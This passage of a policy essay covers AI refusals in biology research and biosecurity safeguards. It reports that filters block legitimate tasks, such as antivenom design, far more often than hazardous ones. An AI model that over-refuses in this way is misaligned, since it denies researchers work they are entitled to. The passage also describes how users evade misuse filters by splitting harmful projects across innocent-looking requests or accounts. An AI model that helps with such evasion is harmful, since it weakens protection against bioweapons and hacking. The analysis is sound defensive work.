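The tasks explain much of the difference. A student who asks a general question about viruses will nearly always get an answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the kind of work biologists do, often with data files attached. One task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when they develop antivenom. Some requests in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) concerned toxins and closely regulated pathogens, so a refusal wasn't always a mistake. Refusals are also more disruptive when an agent does the work, because one blocked step can end a long job.

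The evidence suggests that refusals hold back legitimate research without a proportionate gain in safety. Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 tasks that hid a real hazard in the data, such as a request to produce a protein that turned out to be a toxin. Nearly every set-up refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from filters that reacted to words such as "pathogen" before the model had examined anything. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

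Some refusals of harmless requests are avoidable. Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 was the best of their 19 models at separating harmless requests from risky ones, although six others refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than its predecessors and caught no more of the risky requests. Filters that inspect the biology as well as the wording should do better. When models could reason about a task, they sometimes detected a hazard they had otherwise missed.

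Vetted access would help too, since a verified virologist could then ask what an anonymous user can't. But applying takes time, and scientists at small institutions or in poor countries may find it harder to qualify. Nobody has measured how many discoveries the blocks have delayed. A biologist blocked by one model can often use another, which limits the harm to science but also weakens the protection, because someone planning misuse can often switch too.

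### Publicity and scarce specialists

Warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his associates had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda's biological work led to no known attack. Still, a campaign to make biosecurity the most prominent AI risk might interest other groups in biological weapons.

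The general idea is already widely known after Covid-19 and years of headlines, so one more warning probably adds little. Details are more dangerous, and researchers can withhold them. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full set of tasks. Marshall and colleagues found one dangerous subject on which most models answered every question, and published the finding without naming the subject. Scientific American reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the people in its project on AI biothreats to know what they can and can't discuss. But outsiders can't check claims that they aren't allowed to see. Spending can also grow without publicity, since a government could pay for DNA screening and respirators without describing any attacks.

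A more practical objection is that biosecurity may be short of people. If it lacks leaders for large projects, another grant may only move a good leader from one project to another. Tests of AI models also need rare expertise, and BioTIER's 542 questions took 15 specialists with doctorates. But the shortage doesn't limit all biosecurity work. SecureBio had built enough laboratory capacity to process more than 80 samples a week and was running well below it because supplies cost too much.

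Cyber defence is also short of people, including workers who know the equipment at utilities. AI can already relieve part of that shortage by finding software flaws for a small utility. It can do less for a biosecurity project that needs someone to negotiate with governments or run a warehouse of respirators. Extra money could therefore be easier to use well in cyber over the next year or two. Over a longer period, funders can train people, and Coefficient Giving pays for career changes into biosecurity.

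### Safeguards that protect against both

Some work can help with both biosecurity and cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists ways to prevent biological misuse of their models. Several would need little change to work against hackers: verifying users' identities, releasing a new model to a small group first, and monitoring accounts over time for suspicious patterns.

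The two fields also share weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a user can get past a filter by dividing a harmful project into innocent-looking requests or spreading it over several accounts. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 divided its work this way. A developer that learned to recognise the pattern in hacking could look for it in biology, where there are far fewer cases to learn from. Stolen identities or a dishonest insider would defeat checks in either field, and Chan and colleagues note that such insiders can bypass verification and monitoring altogether.

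The overlap has limits. To vet a virologist, a developer needs to know about their laboratory and research, whereas a security tester has to show permission to probe a particular network. A filter that detects malware won't detect a toxin. None of these checks applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

Developers could also pass warnings to other industries. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that they share information about AI misuse with DNA suppliers and help improve the suppliers' screening. If an AI company closed an account after repeated alarming questions about a virus, a supplier might want to know before it filled that person's order. Privacy law would complicate such a warning, and a mistaken one could harm an innocent scientist. Banks already face a similar problem when they exchange reports of suspected fraud, so designers of a system for biology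 could learn from them.
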